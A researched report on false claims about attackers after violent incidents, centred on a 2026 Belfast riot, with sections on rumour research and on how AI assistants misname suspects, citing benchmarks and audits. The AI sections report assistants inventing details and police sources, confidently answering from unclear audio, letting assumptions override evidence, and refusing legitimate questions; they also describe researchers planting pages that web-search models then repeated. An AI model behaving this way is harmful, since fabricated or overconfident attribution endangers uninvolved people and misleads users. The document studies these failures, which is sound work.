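The *Stakeholder update* (2026) from the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) logs the force's announcements. Officers announced the arrest at 12.16 am. At 9.50 am they gave the victim's age range and condition and said they believed the suspect was Somali. At 12.36 pm they corrected this to Sudanese and warned of inaccurate posts about the victim. At a 3 pm press conference they said they were not looking for anyone else and had no information suggesting terrorism.

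Calls for action were spreading at the same time. *From posts to protests* (O'Connor, Manzi and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found that far-right activist Tommy Robinson's X post about the attack drew seven million views. He posted it at 11.39 pm on the Monday, barely an hour after the attack. The Journal's *'Civil war is coming'* reports that a list of protest locations he posted just after 2 pm on Tuesday had more than 8.4 million views. Elon Musk shared the list. People gathered from 6 pm, and a bus was on fire soon after 8.15 pm, more than seven hours after the police had corrected the suspect's nationality.

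People falsely claimed online that the victim was a child, that he had died and that the attacker had beheaded him. A county councillor in the Republic of Ireland shared the claim that he was dead. Both the false claims and corrections circulated before the riot. *What we know so far about the stabbing in Belfast* (Raymond and McDermott, 2026) reported on Tuesday afternoon that the victim was alive and in his forties. People also shared a photograph of a different injured man in a hospital bed. Police said they believed that such images were "being used to arouse fear and hatred".

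The claim about a second attacker came from a woman on an activist's livestream, who said she had heard it from someone else. *Debunked* (Raymond, 2026) found that the livestream had about 12,500 views on X, while a clip posted to Instagram in the early hours of Wednesday had more than 339,000. Most people therefore saw the claim after Tuesday, the worst night, so the clip can hardly explain what happened then. Police had said on Tuesday afternoon that they were not seeking anyone else.

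An AI assistant played a small part. Within hours of the video appearing, a far-right group published screenshots in which it had apparently given Google's Gemini the audio and asked what the attacker was shouting. O'Connor and colleagues say the sound quality was very poor but that Gemini, according to the screenshots, gave a confident answer. The group presented this answer as evidence to justify action against Belfast's Muslims. The group had a motive to mislead, and there is no figure for how many people saw the screenshots. They show how someone can use an assistant's answer as proof, but not that this answer brought anyone onto the streets. Other AI-generated images served as posters advertising the protests and road closures.

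WNYC's *Police blast water cannons at protesters amid unrest over stabbing in Belfast* (2026) reports that on Tuesday night masked men set fire to homes they believed housed immigrants, and firefighters rescued several people from burning houses. Some of the men went door to door, saying they were looking for immigrants. The fire service attended 62 incidents between 7 pm and midnight, and police listed disorder in eleven places outside Belfast. There was more violence on Wednesday night, on a smaller scale.

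PSNI's *Chief Constable's Accountability Report* (2026) states that by early July police had arrested 34 people and charged 26. It also reports that 49 officers had been injured and that the policing had cost an estimated £5.4 million. The number of people driven out is less certain. FactCheckNI's *Disorder in NI* (2026) reports that 86 households had contacted the public housing authority about the unrest by 14 June, and that community groups estimated that about 200 adults and children had fled their homes in Belfast. It found no good evidence for a Facebook claim that more than 400 migrant families had left Northern Ireland. The Irish Times' *Dozens of families left homeless after Northern Ireland race riots, data shows* (2026) reports that in September some immigrants were still staying with friends and relatives or sleeping on the floors of places of worship.

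People also posted lists of addresses online. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Note of PSNI Briefing to Board Members on Ongoing Disorder* (2026) records the chief constable saying that police knew of the lists but had so far seen no attacks on specific addresses from them. The attackers on Tuesday may simply have known or guessed which houses belonged to immigrants. The chief constable also said there was no evidence yet that paramilitary groups had organised the violence.

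There would very likely have been a riot even without the false story that the victim was a dead child. A stranger had tried to kill a man in the street, the video was real, and the suspect was a recent migrant from Sudan. Those facts were enough for people who wanted to blame migrants, and much of the mobilisation relied on them. The false story probably made some people angrier, as the false report of Bandy's death did in Harlem. PSNI said on 15 June that there had been "extreme, anti-immigration disinformation" throughout the disorder, but its statement does not show how many rioters the disinformation influenced.

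Belfast also suggests that releasing facts about a suspect quickly may not prevent disorder. Police gave the suspect's nationality within about 11 hours, and when they got it wrong, they corrected it in less than three hours. This protected other people from a false accusation, and unlike in Boston, no wrongly named suspect became a target. But it could not calm people who were angry about migration, because the correct information confirmed that the suspect was a migrant. One popular post on 9 June even accused the police of withholding details about him, according to O'Connor and colleagues.

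### What recurs

| Case and false claim | Who vouched for it | Time until violence | Toll | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit 1943: a baby thrown off a bridge, a woman raped | A man posing as a police sergeant; word of mouth | Hours | 34 dead | Good for the spread, but fighting came first |
| Pamplona 2004: ETA bombed Madrid | The Spanish government | Two days | 1 dead | Strong |
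| Boston 2013: a missing student was a bomber | Reddit users and journalists | No violence | Threats and abuse | Strong for the abuse |
| Mandalay 2014: teashop owners raped an employee | A well-known monk | About a day | 2 dead | Good, though organisers may have used it as a pretext |
| India 2017–18: strangers are stealing children | Relatives and neighbours | Days or weeks | 33 dead by July 2018 | Strong |
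| Sri Lanka 2018: sterilisation pills in food | A filmed "confession" | Hours in Ampara | At least 2 dead around Digana | Strong in Ampara, partial in Digana |
| Belfast 2026: the victim was a dead child | A councillor and online activists | Less than a day | 49 officers injured, about 200 people displaced | Weak |

Most of these cases are well known because violence followed, so they cannot show how often the same conditions don't lead to violence. They do suggest a warning sign, because the accusation usually had support from a source its audience trusted. That source did not need to be powerful; in Spain it was a government, but in an Indian village it could be a cousin with a phone. The group in Belfast tried to use Gemini in the same way, as an outside authority that appeared to confirm what they already believed.

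The attackers also had a target they could recognise. In Mandalay and Ampara it was a Muslim business, and in Rainpada it was five strangers. There was no such target in Boston because nobody knew where Tripathi was. In most of the other cases, older grievances made people ready to blame a particular group, although in India fear for children seems to have mattered more.

Of the features these cases share, slow or distrusted authorities are the least consistent. In Mandalay the truth came out weeks late, and in Madrid the government was the source of the error. But police in India and Belfast contradicted false claims before people died or lost their homes. In India the denials did not reach or persuade enough people, and in Belfast they did not address the main reason for the anger.

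## What research shows about rumours causing violence

Nobody keeps a list of the rumours that don't lead to violence, so the well-known cases above cannot show how often a rumour leads to a riot. Suppose ten riots happened in a year and a false rumour came before each one. The chance of such a rumour ending in a riot would be one in two if 20 circulated that year but one in 200 if 2,000 did, and the list of riots would be the same in both cases.

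Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues counted false claims that failed, but they rated the effects each claim could have and did not measure how much violence followed.

Even a complete count would not show that rumours cause violence. A town hostile to migrants will probably produce more rumours about them and more attacks on them, even if the rumours have no effect. Attacks also prompt rumours. To test whether a message causes violence, researchers need to compare places that were alike except in how much people were exposed to it.

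### Explanations of how a rumour works

The best-known theory comes from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, psychologists who studied wartime rumours in the United States. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) they proposed that the strength of a rumour depends on how important the subject is to people and how ambiguous the evidence is:

rumour strength ≈ importance × ambiguity

They multiplied the two because rumours spread only when both are present. People rarely pass on stories about things they don't care about, and they have little need for a rumour when they already have the facts. After a stabbing, both are high, so the formula predicts a burst of rumours during the information void.

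Allport and Postman also showed how a false attribution can arise without anyone lying. They had one person describe a picture to a second, who described it to a third, and so on. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while talking to a Black man on a train. In more than half of the trials with white participants, someone in the chain said the Black man was holding the razor.

The formula explains why rumours spread, but not when they lead to violence. After the Liverpool parade crash, false claims reached millions of people, but nobody rioted. In *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), the political scientist Donald Horowitz studied about 150 riots, mostly in Asia, Africa and the former Soviet Union. He found that rumours of an outrage or a coming attack by the other group regularly preceded the riots. The rumours gave people a justification for violence, made attacking feel like self-defence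 and strengthened those in the crowd who wanted the most extreme action. They also signalled people to gather, since anyone who heard a rumour could guess that their neighbours had heard it and were angry too.

If Horowitz is right, a rumour can matter even to people who only half believe it. A man who wants to attack a mosque but would not go alone learns from the rumour that others will join him that night, so correcting the story may not stop him.

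A rival view is that people already disposed to violence adopt whatever rumour suits them. Shakuntala Banaji and Ram Bhat of the London School of Economics found support for this in *WhatsApp Vigilantes* (2019), a study funded by WhatsApp. Their team spoke to 275 WhatsApp users in four Indian states after the lynchings there. Many users who shared false messages about Muslims or lower-caste people did so because the messages matched what they already thought, and some of them knew how to check a source. The researchers concluded that teaching people to spot fakes would not be enough.

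Interviews like these are good evidence about why people share messages, but weaker evidence about why people kill, because most people who forward a hateful video never attack anyone. Prejudice also explains the kidnapping rumours less well than the messages about Muslims, since frightened parents needed no particular ideology to believe that children were being kidnapped.

The two views disagree about whether removing a rumour can prevent an attack. It may if that particular rumour gets people to act together, but not if another would take its place. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) reviews several studies that suggest a compromise. In Germany, Nazi radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but reduced them where antisemitism had been weak. In the United States, the arrival of broadband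 internet increased racial hate crime only in areas that already had more racism. A message can therefore add to violence even if it works only on people who were already receptive.

### Why an outage or a hill can identify a cause

Researchers cannot ethically send a hateful message to randomly chosen towns and count the attacks, which would be the cleanest test of whether it causes violence. Laboratory experiments, including those on persuasion by AI, can measure changes in belief but not in violence. Economists have instead looked for cases where some people happened not to receive a message, for reasons unrelated to violence.

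Facebook outages can help show whether posts cause attacks on refugees, because local hatred of refugees doesn't cause the outages. If attacks fall during an outage, neither local prejudice nor the week's news is a likely explanation, since the outage changed neither. The comparison also tests for reverse causation, because if attacks merely prompted people to post, an outage would stop the posts without reducing the attacks. Hills that block radio signals allow a similar comparison between places, as long as the villages with and without reception are otherwise similar.

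The method works only if the accident affects violence solely through the medium being studied. A Facebook outage meets that condition fairly well, but a general internet outage meets it less clearly because it also cuts off news sites and email.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) used records of 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. About two-thirds were damage to property. The rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

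To measure hostility online, they counted how many posts on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party, contained the German word for "refugee" each week. They also worked out how many people in each of 4,466 municipalities were active on the page. In simplified form, they then estimated this equation:

attacks per asylum seeker = β × (local AfD page users per head × refugee posts that week) + municipality effect + week effect + controls

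The municipality effect removes lasting differences between places, such as an established neo-Nazi scene. The week effect removes anything that raised attacks equally everywhere. β then shows whether, when there were more posts about refugees, attacks rose more in places with many page users.

Müller and Schwarz compare Bochum and Hannover, which differed by about one standard deviation (a typical gap between municipalities) in their use of the AfD's Facebook page. When posts went from a low level to a high one, the expected rise in attacks was greater in the city with more users, by 35 per cent of the average attack rate. The AfD's vote share had no significant link of this kind once they accounted for page users, which suggests that page use reflected more than support for the party.

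Attack rates were about 40 per cent below average in the weeks of eight national Facebook outages, and 70 per cent below average in 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a particular week. In both cases the link between posts and attacks disappeared.

The 70 per cent figure rests on very little data. If the 3,335 incidents were spread evenly over 4,466 municipalities and 111 weeks, each municipality would have one about every 149 weeks. At that rate, one would expect about two incidents during all 313 outages combined. A looser definition of an outage gave more than 1,200 outages and a similar result, but the expected number of incidents was still only about eight. The estimated effect is also suspiciously large, at more than five times the size of the link that the outages were supposed to remove. Müller and Schwarz explain the difference by saying that an outage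 cuts people off completely, whereas their main comparison is only between places with more and less Facebook use.

The Facebook outages give a better test because about 30 incidents occurred nationally in an ordinary week, but there were only eight such outages. Müller and Schwarz also repeated each analysis with 500 sets of imaginary outages in randomly chosen weeks. The real internet outages gave a stronger result than 97 per cent of the imaginary ones, and the real Facebook outages gave a stronger result than 95 per cent. Coincidence is therefore unlikely but still possible.

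Economists and journalists had already criticised a 2018 draft after The New York Times covered it prominently. The economist Tyler Cowen, drawing on the analyst Ben Thompson, argued in Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) that a shocking event could have driven both the posts and the attacks. The biggest spike followed the mass sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. The week effect accounts for this only if Cologne angered every town equally. If it angered far-right towns more, as seems likely, the main comparison could show an effect that came from their anger rather than from Facebook. The outages are the best evidence against that objection, so it matters a good deal that there were few of them.

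Cowen also mocked the use of a Facebook page for Nutella, the chocolate spread, to measure general Facebook use. The researchers had found locations for 21,915 of the page's users, about five per municipality. Schwarz replied that no local figures for Facebook use existed and that activity on the Nutella page was unrelated to far-right activity (Tidey, 2018, *High Facebook usage linked to anti-refugee attacks in Germany*). The 2019 draft relies mainly on the AfD page and reports similar results with the Nutella measure, so this objection no longer threatens the main finding.

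Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* reported the statistician Dean Eckles's complaint that the draft had no robustness checks for the outage results. It added that the headline estimate had fallen from 50 per cent to 35 per cent between versions. The 2019 draft does include such checks, including one that repeats the internet outage analysis using only incidents from official sources. A peer-reviewed journal published a later version in 2021.

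Cowen's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that violence may fall when Facebook goes down because people were using it to organise attacks, as they might once have used the telephone, even if it never changed their opinions. Müller and Schwarz found a significant link for arson, assault and property damage but not for incidents at demonstrations. That counts somewhat against the idea that Facebook mainly helped people organise, since demonstrations usually need more coordination than property damage. But an arson attack by several people also needs some coordination. The outages don't show whether Facebook persuaded people or helped them organise. The difference matters for policy because a correction can change what people believe but doesn't stop them from coordinating an attack.

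Müller and Schwarz told The New York Times that the effect of social media accounted for about a tenth of anti-refugee violence in Germany. They do not say that social media creates hatred where none existed.

In 2017 Germany passed a law, known as NetzDG, that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete obviously unlawful content. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced hate crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. The reduction estimated in an early draft was small, at 0.9 percentage points for a municipality one standard deviation higher in AfD followers per head.

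The timing of a law is less random than that of a server failure. Arrivals of asylum seekers had fallen from 890,000 in 2015 to under 190,000 in 2017, and anger may have faded fastest in the towns where it had been highest. The law covered criminal content such as incitement to hatred, so it would often not have applied to a polite but false statement about who committed a stabbing.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

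In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsis and made clear that the authorities would not punish killers. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused.

RTLM had one transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and another in the capital, Kigali. Its founders may have chosen those sites to reach their supporters, so simply comparing areas with good and bad reception could be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott instead used radio-engineering software to calculate where Rwanda's many hills blocked the signal. He then compared villages in the same commune (a local district), allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. Villages with better reception did not differ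 significantly from the others in population density, distance from a main road or the other features he checked.

David Yanagizawa-Drott studied the radio station RTLM's effect on the Rwandan genocide. He measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts, about 509,000 in total, and had usable data for 1,065 villages. A village with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than one with none. Few villages had close to full reception, so nationally he attributed only about 51,000 prosecutions, or 10 per cent, to the station.

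The broadcasts also affected people who could not hear them. Militia violence rose in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres had reception, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 16,000 additional militia members to this spillover and 6,000 to direct exposure. Local leaders who heard the station may have gone to nearby villages to recruit.

More prosecutions might mean that people with radios knew more about the courts, so Yanagizawa-Drott ran the same test on Radio Rwanda, a government station with much less extreme content, and found no effect. He also used a household survey that did not depend on prosecutions and found higher mortality in villages with RTLM reception.

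Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, thought radio less important. Most of them said that local people had recruited them face to face, and Straus noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that the two accounts may be compatible. Straus mainly argued that broadcasts matter only within a wider context of violence, and a comparison of villages during a genocide cannot test that, because every village was in that context. The estimate that radio caused 10 per cent of the violence is also consistent with a large role for neighbours and militias.

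Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed killings by commune and found no significant link with RTLM coverage. This is weaker evidence against the estimate than it looks, because averaging over a commune discards the differences in reception that hills create between its villages. The analysis therefore largely compares regions. Reception was best in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived and rebel forces arrived sooner to stop the killing. These regional differences could easily hide an effect of the radio.

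Danning raises the more basic problem that reception differs from listening. About 34 per cent of Rwandan households owned a radio, but according to the estimates only about 20 per cent of the population had reception. People carried radios to hillside fields and listened in bars and at neighbours' houses. One militia member used to listen on the roof of his shop and then climb down to tell people what he had heard, so the broadcast reached his village as a rumour.

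If people in villages with poor reception heard the station anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than the map indicates, and the comparison would normally understate the radio's effect. Danning points out, however, that a government resettlement programme had moved many households to valley bottoms or hillsides. If the choice between the two depended on the terrain, the reception estimates could be systematically wrong, and the error might do more than understate the effect.

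Danning also tested whether data on radio reception helped to predict violence. The full model correctly picked which of two random villages had more prosecutions 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent without the radio data. Danning takes this as a sign that the measure of listening is flawed. The result is a fair reason to treat the 10 per cent figure with caution, but a real but modest cause can add almost nothing to a prediction, especially when other differences between villages are much larger. Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect, since the station sometimes told killers where to find particular people.

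### From a medium to a single false claim

These studies give good reason to think that media can increase violence where people are already hostile. But they measure exposure to a medium or to sustained propaganda, and neither the German nor the Rwandan research isolates the effect of a single false claim about who carried out an attack. Müller and Schwarz counted every post that mentioned refugees, whether it was a lie, a true news story or an opinion. RTLM broadcast for about a year, including more than three months during the genocide, with the support of people who controlled the army.

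RTLM broadcast something close to false attributions when it accused named Tutsi civilians of working with the rebels and read out the licence plates of people trying to escape. But people who heard the accusations also heard the calls for extermination and the promises of impunity, so comparisons between villages cannot show the effect of the accusations alone.

One false claim could have a much smaller effect than these estimates suggest, because it may last only a day and may not be supported by anyone with power over the police. Müller and Schwarz (2020), in a later version of their paper, found that right-wing posts used narrower and more loaded content than news reports, which fits the idea that repetition in a closed group matters. But a false name can reach people when they are angriest and least informed, and it can direct them to a building or a person. An effect that lasted six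 hours in one town would barely show up in a weekly average.

The German figures, which show a 35 per cent rise in incidents, are also little help in estimating the chance of a riot, such as a thousand people gathering outside a hotel, because most of the incidents were small attacks on property.

The British riots of 2024 are difficult to study with the same methods. A researcher would need an accident that kept the false claims about the Southport attacker out of some towns but not others, but X stayed online. Comparing towns by how much they used X might help, but towns that use a platform differently tend to differ in other ways too, which was Cowen's objection about Germany. For a single false claim, the better evidence is still a detailed history of a case such as Ampara or Pamplona, where witnesses recorded what the attackers said to their victims.

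## Why AI assistants name the wrong attacker

Suppose a man has stabbed several people in a town centre. Forty minutes later the police have announced only an arrest, and someone asks an AI assistant, "Was the attacker an asylum seeker?" The right answer is that the police have not said and nobody reliable knows yet. To give that answer, the assistant has to interpret the question, decide whether to search, choose among the results, summarise them and add citations, and it can go wrong at each step.

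### From the question to the search

People who ask an AI assistant about an attacker have usually seen the rumour already, and their wording affects what the search returns. A query containing "attacker" and "asylum seeker" matches a post making the accusation more closely than a police statement that never mentions asylum. Asking "Why did the asylum seeker do it?" is riskier, because the assistant accepts the false premise if it offers any motive.

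The assistant may also answer without searching and, because nothing in its training data matches the attack, deny that it happened. Anyone who wants to claim that the attack was staged can then share the denial as evidence.

A model may also make something up. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of language models on questions about things that do not exist, included a question about where the "Delta Air train crash" took place. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, placed it in a town in New York and gave the disaster a name. Mistral 7B wrote that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport. The researchers also read 64 responses in which models had declined to answer, and 11 of them contained false or invented details. An assistant can therefore say that it cannot identify an attacker and still tell the user something untrue about the attack.

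### What the search returns

Forty minutes after a stabbing, a search may return a short news report quoting the police, some witness posts and many posts by people who are guessing. Search engines generally favour recent pages that match the query. The guesses are as recent as the police statement, and they match the query better. If a hundred accounts have copied one guess, the assistant may receive it several times and treat the copies as separate reports. When a user asks whether a viral post is true, the assistant can cite that same post as evidence.

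Researchers call a topic with few reliable pages a data void. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) put harmless invented claims online, one page per claim, and asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The invented material appeared in 31 per cent of 504 answers, and was most likely to appear when the claim was attached to breaking news. Nearly three-quarters of the answers that used or cited it gave no warning. Sceptical questions made warnings more common but did not reliably keep the material out.

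The claims Guerra and colleagues tested were so obscure that nobody had contradicted them. One said that small aircraft at an air show are always red. A stabbing attracts reporters within the hour, so a single invented page would face more competition from news reports. Only one of the claims was attached to a heavily covered story, and it appeared in one of nine answers. Nine answers are far too few to settle anything, but the result fits the idea that ordinary news coverage gives some protection. The danger is greatest while reporters have little to add about the detail everyone is asking about.

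The assistant must then judge which results to trust, and a site's appearance can mislead it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked seven chatbots about American elections in 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and that only one answer mentioned this. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Still, Channel3Now's resemblance to a news outlet probably misled human readers too after the Southport attack.

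### What goes wrong in the summary

A summary shortens its sources and can easily lose the words that express doubt. Without "alleged to be", for example, the early post about a Muslim immigrant in Southport becomes a statement of fact.

A model can also invent an official source for its claims. *CANDY* (2025), a test of how well language models check Chinese rumours, describes a model that wrongly declared a story true and cited a police report for the suspect's motive, a grudge over land. The paper classes this explanation as a fabrication. Inventing a police source is especially harmful after an attack, because this kind of detail made the false accusations in Boston and Detroit believable.

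Once a name is circulating, the assistant may mix up details about people who share it. A search for a common name returns court reports, social media profiles and old news stories about different people. The assistant may then attribute an innocent person's employer or home town to the attacker, or someone else's criminal record to the suspect. These errors are harder to notice when the name itself is correct.

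Pictures cause a similar error. An assistant given a photograph may search for similar images, or for other pages that show the same one, and take a name from the nearby text. That name may belong to someone who looks similar, or to the photographer, a victim or a passer-by. Reddit users made this mistake without AI after the Boston bombing, and Grok wrongly identified a person on video as Christi Hill. None of the tests described below measures how often this happens, because they all use written questions.

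Other answers are wrong because they are out of date. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) describes a model that correctly gave the death toll of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo as 12. When the researchers then showed it an early post that put the toll at ten and asked whether the post was spreading a rumour, the model answered no because the attack was real, overlooking the incorrect toll. Before the Belfast police corrected the suspect's nationality, an assistant could have reported their statement accurately and still been wrong, and a screenshot of its answer would still have shown the error after the correction.

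Citations let a careful reader catch some of these errors, but the cited page doesn't always support the claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated. Warnings can also come too late. NPR describes a reply from Meta AI that presented a Russian fabrication as a French magazine's reporting and expressed doubt only in its sixth paragraph. Someone who asked a yes-or-no question about an attacker may well have stopped reading by then.

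### The Stanford-led test of same-day news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI assistants over two weeks in February 2026 on news that was usually less than a day old. The Stanford-led team collected articles each day from six BBC News services: US and Canada, Arabic, French for Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, about specific details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. All six assistants could search the web and received the same questions at the same time.

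For four of the days, the researchers also altered the American and Canadian questions so that each contained a false detail. They gave 100 of these questions to each of four assistants and added a sixth answer option, "insufficient information to answer".

| Assistant | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on questions with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
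| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions are good. In a similar test in 2022, the best systems scored about 60 per cent. But the test offered five answers to choose from, which real users don't get. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy fell from 87 per cent with them to about 70 per cent without them. The BBC is also easy to find through a search engine and has high standards, so the assistants would probably do worse on facts that only a small local outlet has reported.

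Every assistant did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 per cent, against 89 to 91 per cent for the other five services. The assistants wrote good Hindi, but they often answered from English-language pages that gave different details. For a question about the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors, the BBC Hindi article gave 7 per cent, while the English sources gave 10 to 12 per cent. Some of the gap came from the BBC's Hindi service covering more local stories, and the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. Many of the Hindi errors concerned village-level incidents, and a lynching like the one in Rainpada would first appear in the news as one of these.

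The assistants gave 1,497 wrong answers. In 39 per cent of them, the search had found nothing useful, and in another 33 per cent it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Failed retrieval therefore accounts for more than 70 per cent of the errors. When an assistant did find the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. When the researchers switched off web search for the American and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

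The remaining errors include several of the failures described above, though in small numbers:

| Error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own assumptions overrode what it had found | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| It mixed up dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| It dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

These shares are rough, because three language models sorted the errors and agreed unanimously on only 55 per cent of them. The shares also measure frequency, which is a poor guide to how much harm an error could do. Attaching a fact to the wrong person was rare, but after an attack such an error could put someone uninvolved in danger. In 21 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, assumptions overrode the evidence. This kind of error could lead an assistant to dismiss a real attack as implausible even after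 a search had found reports of it.

Citations were a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 included a link in 98 per cent of its answers but came fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro linked least often and came third. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 hardly ever did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. They usually found the facts elsewhere, but in the first hour after an attack, the BBC may be the only source for a fact.

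### How much the false-premise scores show

The altered questions were difficult. One BBC article described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe as a group of friends and mountain guides. The altered question asked who the six survivors were and offered the description of the dead as an option. A person skimming the article could choose that option by mistake. "Why did the asylum seeker do it?" contains a much more obvious assumption, so GPT-5's score of 19 per cent does not mean that it would have accepted that assumption four times out of five.

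It also matters whether the user could tell that something was wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78 per cent of the false premises but chose the right option only 46 per cent of the time. In an ordinary conversation, an answer that points out the false premise gives the user some warning even if the rest is mistaken. Grok 4 detected fewer false premises but got more answers right, often because its search found the correct facts. That advantage depends on correct facts being online, which may not be the case 40 minutes after an attack.

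The scores in this test are from early 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released GPT-6, Gemini 4 and later versions of Claude, which may well search better and notice more false premises. But no model can retrieve a statement that the police have not made.

### The audit by public broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public service broadcasters, and the BBC asked journalists to judge whole answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that there were more than 3,000 answers.

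beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* repeats the study's best-known result, that 45 per cent of the answers had a significant problem. Many of these problems concerned sources rather than facts, and poor sourcing was largely why Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. For questions about an attacker, the more relevant figure is the 20 per cent of answers with major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

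The assistants had improved somewhat since a BBC study in February 2025. The October 2025 audit appears to be the latest, although the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The audit is now more than a year old, and at least OpenAI and Google have replaced the models behind the products it covered.

The EBU and BBC also published a toolkit that lists errors journalists should look for, including invented sources, an overconfident tone, answers that change to suit the wording of the question, and refusals to answer legitimate news questions. Whether an attacker was an asylum seeker is a legitimate question, so a flat refusal would be a poor reply. A better one would give the time, report what the police have confirmed and say that they have not described the suspect's background.

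### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard tests chatbots on false claims that are already circulating. In each round, it asks three questions about each of ten such claims, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). One question is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a person who wants help spreading it. The analysts then record whether the chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no answer.

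According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated the false claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they did not answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots that used to say their information was out of date now look things up, and some of what they find is false.

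Correct answers also increased, which the headline leaves out. The chatbots repeated 18 per cent of the claims and did not answer 31 per cent, so they must have debunked the other 51 per cent. A year later they debunked 65 per cent. NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a failure rate that includes non-answers, and it fell from 49 per cent to 35 per cent. Counting a non-answer as a failure is reasonable when fact-checkers have already refuted the claim, but in an information void it would penalise the correct response. Declining to answer kept rumours out of some of the earlier responses, though this was not necessarily good judgement, since many non-answers came from chatbots that could not look anything up or avoided sensitive subjects.

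The results vary a good deal between rounds:

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not stated |

NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) linked June's poor results to a surge of breaking news, including the shooting of two state lawmakers in Minnesota. That would fit what Guerra and colleagues found, but ten claims are too few to show it, because the claims change each time and two or three unusually hard ones could account for the difference between June and July. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) covered 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, which GPT-6 has since replaced. The latest round, in May 2026, also covered 11, and NewsGuard provides the results to people who register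 for the report.

Comparisons between chatbots rest on even less evidence. In August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 17 per cent, according to The Decoder, but each had answered only 30 questions, so they differed by two answers. The worst results are more informative. Desmarais (2025) reports 47 per cent for Perplexity and 57 per cent for Inflection's Pi. Language also matters. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten leading chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese, if non-answers count as failures.

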